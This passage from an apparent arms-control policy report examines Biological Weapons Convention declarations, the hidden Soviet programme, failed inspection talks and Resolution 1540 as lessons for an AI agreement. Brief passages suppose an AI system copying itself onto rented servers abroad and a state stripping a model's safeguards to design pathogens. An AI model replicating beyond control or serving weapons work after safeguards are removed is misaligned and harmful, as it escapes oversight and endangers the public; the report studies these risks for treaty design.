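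The lack of inspections may also weaken national laws. Guthrie mentions the argument that routine visits by international inspectors encourage a state to keep its declarations accurate and up to date. To do that, the state has to know what its laboratories are doing, which requires enforced rules. Without visits, it has less reason to adopt and enforce them.

### The forms

The convention does not mention annual reports. In 1986, at their second review conference, the parties agreed to exchange four kinds of information to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" about each other's biological work. They called these exchanges confidence-building measures.

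Experts from 39 states met the next spring to design the forms, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022). They set an annual deadline of 15 April, which still applies, for reports on the previous calendar year. The UN said that the work would cost its regular budget nothing, but the parties did not explicitly commit to paying for it.

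The parties made the largest changes to the forms in 1991, when they added questions on biodefence programmes, legislation, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. They also added a cover sheet on which a state can tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare". In 2011, they deleted Form D, on contacts between scientists, and made minor changes to the other forms. They have not revised the forms since.

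| Form | Introduced | What it asks about | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | 1986 | Laboratories with the highest level of containment: name, location, funding and type of work | Most work in laboratories with lower containment |
| A, part 2 | 1991 | Biodefence programmes and their facilities, staff and funding | Military biological work in other countries |
| B | 1986 | Outbreaks of disease that depart from the normal pattern | Early news of an outbreak |
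| C | 1986 | How the state encourages publication of relevant research | Work that scientists do not publish |
| E | 1991 | Laws and regulations on weapons, trade in pathogens and laboratory safety | How well the state enforces them |
| F | 1991 | Past offensive and defensive programmes since 1946 | Programmes that the state keeps secret |
| G | 1991 | Plants that make licensed vaccines for humans | Plants that make vaccines for animals |

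Several forms are out of date. For *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues (2024) interviewed 53 experts, 38 of them from national delegations. Some pointed out that free websites now publish outbreak news and scientific papers long before an annual report could. Form B is the convention's nearest equivalent to an incident report, but a state can wait until April 2026 to report an outbreak from January 2025. On the same schedule, an AI system that copied itself could spread for fifteen months before a state reported it.

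The threshold in Form A is harder to fix. Outside biodefence programmes, the form requires details only of laboratories at biosafety level 4, the highest of four levels. Several interviewees said that much of the dangerous research needs only level 2 or 3. But listing every laboratory at those levels could be prohibitively difficult for a country with a large research sector. An AI register based on computing power would have the same problem, because a high threshold would miss small but dangerous models and a low one would produce more entries than a ministry could check.

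### Politically binding

States have never agreed on whether they have to file the annual declarations. Under the 1986 text, the parties "are to implement" the measures on the basis of mutual cooperation. Shearer and colleagues report that states at first described the measures as "politically binding", which means a promise between governments that has no legal force.

In the interviews, some delegations considered annual reporting a real commitment. They argued that the parties had adopted the measures by consensus at a review conference, just as they decide the annual financial contributions that everyone is supposed to pay. Others considered reporting entirely voluntary. Later conferences have tended to support the second view by only urging or calling on states to report. At the 2025 meeting, several delegations suggested making the reports mandatory.

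A legal duty to report would make little practical difference without a penalty, because it would not force anyone to report. But it would give an official who is short of time a better argument for putting the report ahead of other work, and it would let other governments call a missing report a breach.

Daniel Feakes, who heads the support unit, told the same meeting that the reports are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification". He used "declarations" in a narrower sense common among arms control officials, to mean statements that form part of a verification system. Feakes added that the reports were not designed to assess compliance.

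### What Belarus could learn about a Lithuanian laboratory

At that meeting, Belarus asked for more information about Biocity, a large biotechnology park in neighbouring Lithuania that was due to start operating in 2025. Belarus said that the site would include laboratories of at least level 3, for agents that spread through the air. It wanted Lithuania to report on the site in its annual declarations and to show that no dual-use work, meaning research with both peaceful and military applications, could take place there.

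Lithuania filed a report every year from 2000 to 2021. Belarus can read every Lithuanian report, including any that Lithuania has closed to the public. A report on the park's first year would have been due in April 2026.

The first part of Form A might not mention the park at all. A state with no level 4 laboratory only has to indicate the highest level it uses, so Lithuania could tick level 3 without naming any site. The second part would identify the park if it belonged to a biodefence programme. If Lithuania answered that it had no such programme, Belarus would have to decide whether to believe it. Form G would list any plant there that made licensed human vaccines, and Form E would list the safety rules that applied.

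Belarus could therefore learn that high-containment work was going on somewhere in Lithuania and which laws governed it, but probably not which pathogens the park held or what the experiments were for. It could ask Lithuania, and Article V of the convention obliges states to consult each other about such problems, but the forms have no follow-up procedure of their own.

The assurance Belarus wanted is also impossible to give. Almost any laboratory that can study an airborne disease could do some dual-use work, so even an inspector with full access could report only on what the staff were doing at the time.

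The request may not have been purely technical, since Belarus is a close ally of Russia and Lithuania belongs to NATO. Russia has proposed a new form on military biological work in other countries, and several of the experts Shearer and colleagues interviewed thought the proposal was politically motivated. One was interested in the information but could not take the proposal seriously, partly because somebody might use the answers for disinformation. A hostile government can exploit either a detailed report or a gap in one, but a complete report is still usually better for an honest state because it gives third countries something to compare with the accusation.

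### Who files

Participation was poor for decades but has improved considerably since about 2017.

| Years | Reports received each year |
|---|---|
| 1987–1991 | 17, 21, 19, 29, 43 |
| 1992–1996 | 42, 39, 42, 51, 52 |
| 1997–2001 | 46, 41, 38, 40, 41 |
| 2002–2006 | 41, 35, 43, 52, 58 |
| 2007–2011 | 66, 63, 67, 71, 69 |
| 2012–2016 | 69, 65, 72, 73, 83 |
| 2017–2021 | 78, 80, 82, 85, 92 |
| 2022–2025 | fewer than 100, 106, 113, 102 by mid-August |

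The share of parties filing a report each year did not reach half until 2021. It was about 60 percent in 2024, and by mid-August 2025 the support unit had received 14 more reports than at the same point in 2024. Far fewer states file on time, though the number meeting the deadline rose from 39 in 2020 to 67 in 2025. The unit advises on its *How to submit* web page that a late report is much better than none.

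The number of states that had never filed a declaration fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. The support unit's table, which runs to 2021, shows that most of the states that had never filed by then were small or poor, many of them in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific. Some were larger, including Viet Nam, Venezuela, Tanzania and Ghana. Bhutan told the 2025 meeting that many countries with limited resources lack technical capacity rather than political will.

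This is a plausible explanation for most of the missing reports. Japan has promoted a step-by-step approach for such countries, in which a state files whatever it has and adds more later. BWPP (2023), an earlier report in Guthrie's series, suggests that a state might begin with only the summary of its laws. The support unit admits that the absent states have told it little about their reasons.

Lack of capacity is less convincing as an explanation for North Korea, which filed only one declaration between 1987 and 2021, in 1990. Iran filed in 11 of those 35 years, but not from 2017 to 2020. It told the 2025 meeting that it attaches great importance to the measures.

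Nine countries, including the United States, Britain and Russia, filed in all 35 years. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs says China has filed every year since 1989, which matches the table. Regular reporting is weak evidence of compliance. Russia's unbroken record includes the Soviet reports of the late 1980s, when the Soviet Union was hiding a very large biological weapons programme.

### Gaps and errors

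Shearer and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on the quality of the declarations. They interviewed experts from 24 countries between May 2023 and January 2024, promising not to attribute statements to individuals. Many worried about false or missing information. Several thought that states disclose only what they want to, and interviewees also doubted that states would report anything incriminating or anything not already available elsewhere.

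This evidence consists of opinions from people who know the system well. The researchers did not check the declarations against the facts, so their work cannot provide an error rate. They invited more than 160 people and offices, and those who accepted may care more about the declarations than those who did not. Still, the declarations are supposed to reassure delegations, and many of the 38 interviewees who work on or with those delegations were not reassured.

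Some errors in the declarations are unintentional. Governments disagree on what counts as biodefence, and key terms change slightly in translation. States also interpret the cover sheet's box for "nothing new to declare" in different ways. Relevant work may be spread across several ministries, universities and companies, so the official who fills in the forms can easily miss some of it.

Many of these officials are also new to the job. The support unit surveyed about 60 participants at a workshop for national contact points in late 2024. Forty-two percent had worked on the reports for only one or two years, about half felt they needed some guidance or significant help, and a third spent more than two weeks on each report.

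### A support unit that may not analyse the reports

Until 2006, the UN's disarmament department simply bound the reports together and sent them to the parties. The compilation was typically over 1,000 pages long, in a mixture of six languages. The department had no explicit authority to send reminders to states that had not filed.

The Implementation Support Unit took over in 2007. It sends a reminder three months before the deadline, receives the reports, puts them on a website, trains officials on request and publishes participation figures. It is very small. Five staff members and an intern served as the secretariat of the parties' annual meeting in December 2025, according to the *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) from UNODA, the UN disarmament office to which the unit belongs. The convention's whole annual budget is about $2 million.

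The unit has no mandate to analyse the reports. It can announce that 113 states filed, but it cannot compare one year's list of laboratories with the next, point out a contradiction or tell the parties how many have a law against biological weapons. Switzerland and several other countries want it to compile factual information from the reports. Iran asked where this information would come from and insisted on excluding open sources, which would prevent the unit from comparing a report with a news article.

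The parties are therefore supposed to examine the reports themselves, but few do so regularly. In the workshop survey, 29 percent of respondents never looked at other countries' reports, 30 percent hardly ever did, 34 percent did sometimes and 7 percent did regularly. The respondents were not a representative sample, and intelligence agencies may read the reports more carefully. But if the officials responsible for the system rarely read each other's reports, the system probably builds little confidence among their governments.

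Language barriers were long part of the problem. A third of the reports from 2017 to 2021 were in languages other than English, and one interviewee recalled estimates that translating them all would cost about $1 million a year. Since March 2024, the unit's website has offered machine translation between the six official UN languages, so translation costs are no longer a good reason to leave a report unread.

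Outside experts could help read the reports, but most are closed to them. Each state decides whether to make its report public. In August 2025, 35 percent of that year's reports were public, and Shearer and colleagues found that only 31 of the 104 reports for 2023 were. Several of their interviewees suggested that some governments may not know their reports are restricted, because they chose that setting years ago and never revisited it.

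An AI agreement could avoid this at little expense by requiring that every report be published unless the state that submitted it asks to withhold a particular passage. Some delegations have suggested a similar rule for the convention. Negotiators could also let the body that receives the reports compare them and publish its findings, which would take a few more staff but no inspectors.

### The case for the declarations

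The strongest argument for the reports is that writing them helps the states themselves. Many delegations told Shearer and colleagues that collecting the information helped them understand their own laboratories and biodefence systems. It also forced ministries to talk to each other when they rarely had before, and it showed them gaps in their laws. Many interviewees said the first report takes by far the most work. After that, a government has a list of contacts and a document to update.

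A similar exercise would be useful for AI, because many governments probably do not know which organizations in their country train or run frontier models, and a ministry that had to list them would have to find out. The list would go out of date much faster than a list of laboratories, so an annual update might not be enough.

The system also brings officials from different countries together. Between 2022 and August 2025, the support unit held 55 training events for 1,888 participants from 145 parties, and experts from 22 countries shared their methods. Feakes attributed the rise in reporting largely to this work, which depends on voluntary donations. He warned that the progress could reverse if the money stopped.

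The reports give outside analysts a baseline. States have submitted more than 2,300 since 1987, and all of them are on the website, although the public can read only some. An analyst can see when a laboratory first appears in the reports, whether a biodefence programme has grown and whether a state's account fits the published research. If investigators later discover an undeclared biodefence site, the old reports show that the state either hid it or did not know about it. The interviewees emphasized that the reports need corroboration from other sources.

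These benefits are mainly administrative. The duty to report has made some governments better informed and perhaps more careful about their laws. The delegations did not describe a case in which reporting made a state give up work it wanted to do.

### The case against them

A state that doesn't submit a declaration faces almost no consequences. The support unit sends a reminder, and the state's name is missing from that year's list. Shearer and colleagues describe a cycle in which low participation makes the reports less valuable, so governments see less reason to spend weeks preparing one. The recent growth in reporting suggests that training can break this cycle for countries that were willing but unable to report, but training doesn't address governments that prefer not to.

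States can also file false reports with little risk, because nobody is formally responsible for checking answers or asking about them. A few delegations said they had privately raised questions with other governments, but this appears to be rare. Many interviewees wanted a way to validate the information, though they worried that it would seem confrontational and discourage states from filing.

The parties have hardly discussed the problem at their annual meetings. They could not hold substantive discussions in 2023 or 2024. In 2025, they failed to agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, and they adopted their final report on the first of three scheduled days. A separate working group has been negotiating since 2023. On 21 August 2026, its members provisionally agreed on the text about confidence-building measures, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working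 Group* (2026). This text will lapse if they cannot agree on the rest of the package, and their last scheduled session begins on 7 December.

In the workshop survey, 77 percent of the officials who answered saw value in discussing the reports collectively. This would go one step beyond the current system by having states question each other's reports, and it would give officials a reason to read them. It would not require access to any state's laboratories.

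## The hidden Soviet weapons programme and the search for inspections

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and belonged to it from the day it took effect in 1975, but ran an enormous secret weapons programme in breach of it until 1992. From 1987 it also filed a declaration every year. This case is the most severe test of a system of national laws and reports, and a large part of why many governments have wanted inspections ever since.

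### A secret programme inside the treaty

Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons work soon after they signed the convention in 1972. They created Biopreparat, an organization that officially developed vaccines and other medical products. Its institutes worked alongside older military laboratories to prepare anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases for use in weapons. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. Many of the scientists believed the United States was cheating too, although President Richard Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969.

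On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and drifted over neighbourhoods to the south. Scientists who later investigated the outbreak documented at least 66 deaths. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*, an American commentary, puts the toll at more than 100.

When the United States asked in 1980 about the outbreak, the Soviet government said that people had eaten meat from infected animals. The lie was believable because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock in the region and contaminated meat can kill. The security police had confiscated hospital records, so foreigners had little to check the story against. In 1988, Soviet doctors presented the story to scientists in the United States, and some of them found it plausible.

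The convention provided ways to pursue the matter, but they did not resolve it. Consultation under Article V produced only the Soviet story about contaminated meat. Article VI lets a state complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### What the declarations left out

The Soviet Union filed five annual declarations between 1987 and 1991, while the programme was running, and disclosed no offensive work in any of them. The omission was easy because the original forms had no questions about weapons programmes. An official could have described a weapons institute as a civilian laboratory and answered the remaining questions more or less truthfully without mentioning the weapons work.

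When the parties added a question about past programmes to the reporting forms in 1991, the British and American governments already knew much of the answer from other sources.

Their main source was Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in October 1989. He described Biopreparat's real purpose and scale. American and British leaders then confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, mostly in private, because they did not want to endanger other arms control talks or weaken him at home. The Soviet government denied the accusations but let a joint team visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991.

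The visitors saw equipment that was hard to explain as vaccine research, including a chamber for testing how explosions spread microbes through the air. At a virus institute in Siberia, a laboratory worker told a British inspector that staff were working with smallpox, which only two other laboratories in the world were supposed to hold. More senior colleagues quickly denied it. The inspectors left convinced that the programme was real, but they had no evidence that their hosts would accept as proof.

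In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet programme had continued in breach of the convention. He banned further work by decree and told a newspaper that the military had caused the 1979 Sverdlovsk outbreak, which happened while he was the Communist Party chief there. In its declaration for 1992, Russia acknowledged offensive work up to March of that year, though American and British officials considered the declaration incomplete. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, moved to the United States later in 1992 and supplied much more detail.

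Independent scientists could then settle what had happened in Sverdlovsk. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes hidden from the security police, and these showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson mapped where the victims had been on 2 April. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, downwind of the laboratory, and animals had died in villages farther along the same path.

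### Visits that stopped at the military's gates

In September 1992, the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit each other's biological sites. They would start with non-military sites, which the visitors could choose, and go on to military ones. American and British experts visited several Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian experts visited American and British sites, including some that belonged to drug companies.

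The arrangement broke down over the military laboratories. Russia would not open its own without wider access in return, and the three governments never agreed on terms. The visits had ended by the second half of the 1990s. The laboratory in Sverdlovsk and its two main sister sites remained closed to the visitors.

Inspections agreed on paper therefore proved little better than declarations once Russia lost interest. They had begun because a defector's evidence and the Soviet collapse put Russia under pressure, which did not last. New Paradigms Forum reports that Russia has never properly declared the programme's end and that President Vladimir Putin has gone back to denying that it ever existed. Russia's own 1992 declaration contradicts him. This is one of the few clear benefits of the declarations in this case, because a government cannot easily take back an admission it has put on file.

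### How much a clean report proves

The Soviet case suggests that a clean report, in which a state declares no violation, is worth very little. A simple calculation shows how little, using illustrative numbers because nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose each of 1,000 states has a 20 percent chance of violating the treaty. On average, 200 would be violators and 800 would be honest. The honest states all report no violations. Violators have a strong incentive to do the same, so suppose 95 percent of them, or 190, also report no violations, while the other ten admit theirs.

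A reader now has 990 clean reports, of which 190 are false. The chance that a state with a clean report is violating the treaty is 190 divided by 990, or about 19 percent. In the notation of probability, with V for a violation and C for a clean report:

P(V | C) = (0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.80) = 0.19 / 0.99 ≈ 0.19

The report has lowered the reader's suspicion only from 20 percent to 19, because honest and dishonest states write nearly the same thing.

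Now suppose outside sources, such as defectors, satellites, journalists or intelligence agencies, expose half of the false reports. That leaves 95 false reports among the 895 that nobody has contradicted, so the chance of a violation falls to about 11 percent.

| What the reader knows | Honest states | Violators | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 800 | 200 | 20.0% |
| The state filed a clean report | 800 | 190 | 19.2% |
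| The state filed a clean report and no outside source contradicts it | 800 | 95 | 10.6% |
| There are no reports, and no outside source has exposed the state | 800 | 100 | 11.1% |

The last row counts most against the minimal model. If the same outside sources had exposed half of the violators without any reporting system, the chance would still have fallen to 11.1 percent. The reports lower it by a further half a percentage point.

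A detailed declaration may raise the share of violators that outsiders expose, because it gives a defector or an analyst something specific to contradict. This is a good argument for asking precise questions, but it doesn't apply to a form on which a state need only tick "nothing to declare".

Even good outside sources leave a lot of doubt. To bring the chance of a violation below 5 percent, they would have to expose nearly four in five of the false reports. They also make mistakes. Lewis (2026) recalls in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to connect it with weapons. If outside sources wrongly accused 5 percent of the honest states in the example, 40 of the 135 accused states would be innocent.

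Exposure is also slow. Pasechnik defected more than 14 years after the convention came into force. If outsiders have a 5 percent chance each year of exposing any given violator, they need about 14 years to expose half of all violators. After one year, a clean report that no one has challenged still has about an 18 percent chance of being false. A delay that long was already dangerous with anthrax, and an AI developer can train several generations of models in a small fraction of 14 years.

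### The inspection protocol of 2001

The parties tried to fix the problem in 1994 by setting up the Ad Hoc Group, a negotiating body open to all of them, to draft a legally binding addition to the convention. By spring 2001, its Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete draft of about 200 pages.

The draft protocol would have made declarations compulsory for biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories and certain production plants. A new international organization would have checked these declarations by visiting declared sites, chosen partly at random. It would have given advance notice, and the host would have decided how much the visitors saw. If a declaration was unclear, the organization could have asked questions and, if necessary, made a further visit. If one state accused another of a violation, it could have sent investigators, including to sites the accused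 state had not declared.

In July 2001, the United States rejected the draft and any further work based on it. American officials gave several reasons:

- The protocol would not catch violators. Laboratories can use the same equipment for vaccines and for weapons, so a visitor would rarely find proof, and a state could do its secret work elsewhere.
- Visits would put American biodefence secrets and the commercial secrets of drug companies at risk.
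- The protocol could weaken export controls, because some states wanted it to guarantee them easier access to biotechnology.

Supporters replied that the protocol could be useful without catching every violator. Compulsory declarations and visits would force a cheating state to maintain a convincing false story in front of experts, at every declared site, for years. The 1991 visits partly support this argument, since the visitors learned more from one unguarded answer about smallpox than from five years of declarations. But the visits also support the American argument, because the hosts denied what the experts had seen and the experts could not prove them wrong.

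Supporters answered the concern about secrecy by noting that the host would control access, as American negotiators had wanted. That control made the visits safer for drug companies but also less likely to find anything, so the United States was partly objecting to a weakness it had helped to create. In September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects, including a test model of a germ bomb. US officials considered the projects defensive and legal. Critics replied that the government had left them out of its annual declarations, and that a protocol would have had to resolve this kind of ambiguity.

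The American objection to verification is more widely held now than in 2001. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some specialists on the convention increasingly believe true verification may be impossible, because an observer cannot immediately tell legitimate research from a covert weapons programme.

The US withdrawal ended the negotiation after seven years of work, according to Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign policy magazine. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) adds that some delegates wanted to continue without the United States but could not, because the Ad Hoc Group decided everything by consensus.

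That November, the Bush administration published an alternative that was close to the minimal model. It asked each state to pass strict criminal laws against biological weapons and to supervise its own laboratories, and it added a UN procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks. After the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States that autumn, individual criminals seemed a more urgent danger than foreign governments. National law is a reasonable tool against criminals, but it does nothing about a government that breaks its own law.

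### The working group since 2022

For two decades, the parties did not negotiate on verification at all. In 2022, their ninth review conference broke the deadlock by setting up a working group open to every party. Its mandate covers seven subjects, which the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists:

- international cooperation and assistance
- developments in science and technology
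- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- help for a state that has suffered or fears a biological attack
- organization and finance.

The long list is a bargain between groups of states. Many poorer countries care most about cooperation and access to biotechnology, and would not agree to talks about verification alone. All the items on the list have to pass together and by consensus, so a dispute about export licences can hold up an agreement on inspections.

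The group had 60 working days over four years, and the conference urged it to finish before the end of 2025, but it did not. When the December 2025 session closed, delegates had worked through only about 20 of the 29 pages of the chair's draft report and agreed on roughly half of the text. CBW Events' *‘Slow, slow, park, park, slow’* (2025) reports that Russia proposed changes more often than any other delegation. Guthrie, who writes the series and was in the room, could not tell whether Russia was being careful or stalling. Iran repeatedly proposed amendments that nobody else supported.

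Russia's procedural objections also cut the following week's annual meeting to a single day, as CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) records. None of the dozen or so delegations that spoke expressed explicit support for the objections.

The 2026 sessions went better. In February, the share of the text that delegates had at least informally agreed on rose from about 60 to 75 percent. By the end of August, it was 93.5 percent, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). These figures slightly overstate the progress, because negotiators settle the easy paragraphs first.

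Delegations disagreed throughout the year about whether verification rules must be legally binding and how much of the convention they should cover. In February, some delegations argued that no effective verification system is voluntary, while others wanted to combine binding and voluntary measures. In August, the United States again raised questions about the words "legally-binding". The United States wanted verification to cover only the ban itself and the duty to destroy existing weapons, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Many other delegations wanted it to cover more of the convention, and some wanted to include the promise to share biotechnology, which would let them accuse rich countries of violations for refusing exports.

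A compromise in August settled almost all of the text on what future verification talks might cover. The hardest remaining disputes are over trade restrictions, an assistance fund, how much power the annual meeting should have between review conferences, and whether the new bodies must also decide by consensus. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, an analysis by NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes controls on transfers of biological materials and technology as deeply contested.

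The group's last session will run from 7 to 11 December 2026. As the August session closed, Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement the process risked "imploding" and going back to where it was in 2021. Some delegates privately wondered whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons.

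Agreement on the October 2025 draft would not bring inspections soon. The draft recommended that the parties set up another working group, this one limited to compliance and verification, to consider compulsory declarations, on-site checks, ways to investigate accusations and possibly a new international agency. The group would report to the review conference after next, which is due in 2032, 57 years after the convention came into force.

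The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged declarations for almost 40 years and are still discussing how to organise talks on verification. This delay is the strongest argument against signing an AI agreement that starts with reporting alone and promises inspections later, because supporters of that approach expect the early steps to build trust for the later ones. The agreement could reduce the risk of a similar delay by setting a date for a vote on stronger measures and letting a large majority adopt them, though the major powers might then refuse to sign.

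### The American proposal to verify with AI

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel notes that for decades American officials had given tepid and ambiguous answers to calls for binding verification.

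The government published no plan. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), published by The Trench and written by a specialist who has attended meetings of the convention for 29 years, gives the fullest account of what followed. The United States submitted no paper on the idea to the December 2025 session, but it held a lunchtime event on 15 December. According to the flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), the event would explain "What exactly is AI?" Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help states fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supplies, detect outbreaks early and screen orders for synthetic DNA. On verification, he said only that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", and the closing remarks on verification did not mention AI. When a campaigner asked how anyone would test such a system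 or keep it trustworthy, the officials avoided the question.

Most of the uses DiNanno listed would improve national implementation and reporting, where they could be valuable. AI could also make outside sources more effective, which is what matters in the calculation above. Before machine translation, few officials had time to compare a foreign declaration with thousands of scientific papers, job advertisements and customs records. An AI system can do this for every party each year, in any language.

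The system would still depend on what people had written down or photographed. In the Soviet case, the decisive evidence was in Pasechnik's memory and in tissue samples that two pathologists had hidden, and software reading public documents would have found neither. A government that knows how the system works could also plant reassuring documents. The states would also have to agree on who runs it. Iran already objects to the convention's support unit using open sources at all, and few governments would accept an accusation based on an American model they could not examine.

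### What carries over to AI

The Soviet case is very strong evidence that declarations cannot detect a determined state's secret programme. Five years of declarations neither stopped the work nor exposed it. A state also did not need to be a superpower to violate the convention. South Africa, another party, ran a much smaller secret programme in the 1980s and early 1990s.

Inspectors also struggle to catch such states. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had far greater powers in Iraq than the protocol would have given anyone, yet Iraq denied until 1995 that it had ever had an offensive biological programme. The inspectors got Iraq to admit it largely by using suppliers' records, which showed that Iraq had imported tonnes more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. The equivalent for AI would be records of chip sales and rented computing power. Companies outside the suspect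 country hold these records and could be required by treaty to report them.

This history is much weaker evidence about states that are willing to comply. Almost all parties to the convention seem to be in this group, and biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared. CBW Events gives the convention a major part of the credit. Lewis suggests instead that states hold back because the weapons, though easy to make, are unpredictable, hard to deliver and likely to infect the attacker's own side. If that is the main reason for restraint, most states would have avoided biological weapons even without a treaty, and their reports of compliance are accurate but are not the reason they comply.

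Autonomous replication resembles the second situation more than the first. Governments have little to gain from it, so most breaches would be accidents or negligence by companies. A government has less reason to hide a company's accident than its own weapons programme. If only 30 percent of violators filed clean reports, instead of 95 percent, the chance of a violation despite a clean report would fall from 20 percent to about 7 percent, even without outside sources. The 30 percent is illustrative, like the other figures, but it shows that a report's value depends mostly on how tempting it is to lie.

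A ministry could lose that advantage if it cannot see what its companies are doing. It could unknowingly file reports that omit incidents, and these would be as misleading as deliberate lies. For replication, the weak point is therefore likely to be domestic. Reports will be informative only if national law makes companies disclose incidents to the ministry, protects employees who come forward, and punishes concealment more heavily than the accident itself.

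Governments might still hide an accident out of embarrassment, as the Soviet government did after Sverdlovsk. The Soviets could do this because all the evidence was on their own territory, where the police could collect it. But an AI system that copied itself onto rented servers abroad would leave logs in other countries, and companies there could contradict a false report within days.

State use of AI to help develop weapons is much closer to the Soviet programme, and in some ways harder to detect. A government laboratory could remove the safeguards from a model and use it to design a pathogen on ordinary computers inside a classified building. At that stage it would need no fermenters, test chambers or workforce of tens of thousands, so there would be fewer potential defectors and no pathogen that could leak. Lewis points out that biological weapons are already difficult to verify remotely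 without the host's consent. Declarations would do almost nothing to reduce this danger. They could still help with companies whose public models give dangerous advice to private users, since outsiders can test those models and compare the results with the report.

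## Security Council Resolution 1540: national laws and reports to a committee

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) combines national laws with international reports, much as the minimal model does, but applies them to private actors instead of governments. It requires every country to pass laws barring terrorists, smugglers and other non-state actors from access to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It also calls on each country to describe its laws to a committee that has no inspectors. A government has far less reason to lie about a terrorist's laboratory than about its own, so the resolution mostly avoids the problem that made the Soviet declarations unreliable.

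### Three binding duties and a request

*UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a summary by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, traces the idea to a speech US President George W. Bush gave to the UN General Assembly in 2003. The main weapons treaties bind only the states that join them, and most of their rules concern governments. The danger of this gap became obvious in early 2004, when Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear programme, confessed on television to passing nuclear technology to other countries. Khan's network had made centrifuge parts for Libya at a factory in Malaysia, which had no proper export control law.

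The Council adopted the resolution unanimously that April under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it make binding decisions about threats to international peace. Its first three paragraphs impose duties on all states:

1. They must not support non-state actors that try to obtain or use these weapons.
2. They must adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, possess, move or use the weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, assistance and financing.
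3. They must control the materials, which means keeping track of them, guarding them, policing borders and licensing exports.

The resolution does not define "appropriate" or "effective", so governments have a lot of freedom in how they write these laws.

Reporting has a weaker legal status than passing laws, because the fourth paragraph only "calls upon" states to send a first report within six months. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organization, regards the first three paragraphs as legally binding and the rest as politically binding. A state therefore violates international law if it has no law against private nuclear weapons, but probably not if it never reports.

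### How the committee keeps track

The committee consists of all 15 members of the Security Council, and a group of up to nine experts does much of the detailed work. For each state, the committee keeps a matrix, a standard table of measures the state could have taken. The 1540 Committee's *Review of the status of implementation of UN SC resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016) gives a total of 64,076 possible measures for 193 states, or 332 each. One entry might show whether a state forbids private manufacture of chemical weapons, and another whether it punishes exporting nuclear material without a licence.

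The experts start with the state's report. They add official information that the government has published or given to other international organizations, then send the draft matrix to the state for comment. The committee then approves and publishes the matrix. According to a background paper by the 1540 Committee (2016), the experts had to rely increasingly on sources other than national reports when they updated the matrices between 2014 and 2016.

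The 1540 experts can fill in much of a country's matrix even if its government stops writing to them. This is a clear improvement on the Biological Weapons Convention, whose support unit may not count how many parties have a law. But the 1540 experts collect mostly legal texts, and they have no right to enter a laboratory or check a border post.

Committee members and experts visit countries only by invitation. They made 21 visits between 2011 and early 2016, mainly to discuss gaps in national laws with officials from several ministries. Some visits led directly to a first report or to a voluntary action plan, in which a government lists the measures it intends to take. By August 2025, 39 states had submitted plans, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025). Costa Rica is preparing one, and more than 40 people from nearly 20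 ministries and institutions attended a workshop on it in April 2026.

The committee also matches states that need help with governments and organizations that offer it, but this has not worked very well. In 2016 the committee called matching one of its most challenging functions, and it received no new requests in 2022 or in the first seven months of 2025. This does not mean that states need no help, because many get it through other programmes that nobody reports to the committee.

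Any committee member can hold up the experts' work by objecting to their proposals. The United States wants the committee to supervise the experts less, while Russia wants the committee to direct them strictly, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by the independent organization Security Council Report. In November 2025, the United States complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings.

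The committee must also approve appointments to its group of experts. The group had only three experts in 2023, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2024), and six in March 2026, when the committee also had no chair because Council members were still negotiating over who would lead which committee. An AI agreement could reduce this problem by giving its experts fixed terms and letting them update national records without asking permission each time.

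The Council created the committee for no more than two years but has repeatedly extended its mandate, which now runs until 30 November 2032. The next comprehensive review is due by December 2027. To prepare for it, the committee invited states to update their matrix information by the end of May 2026, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026).

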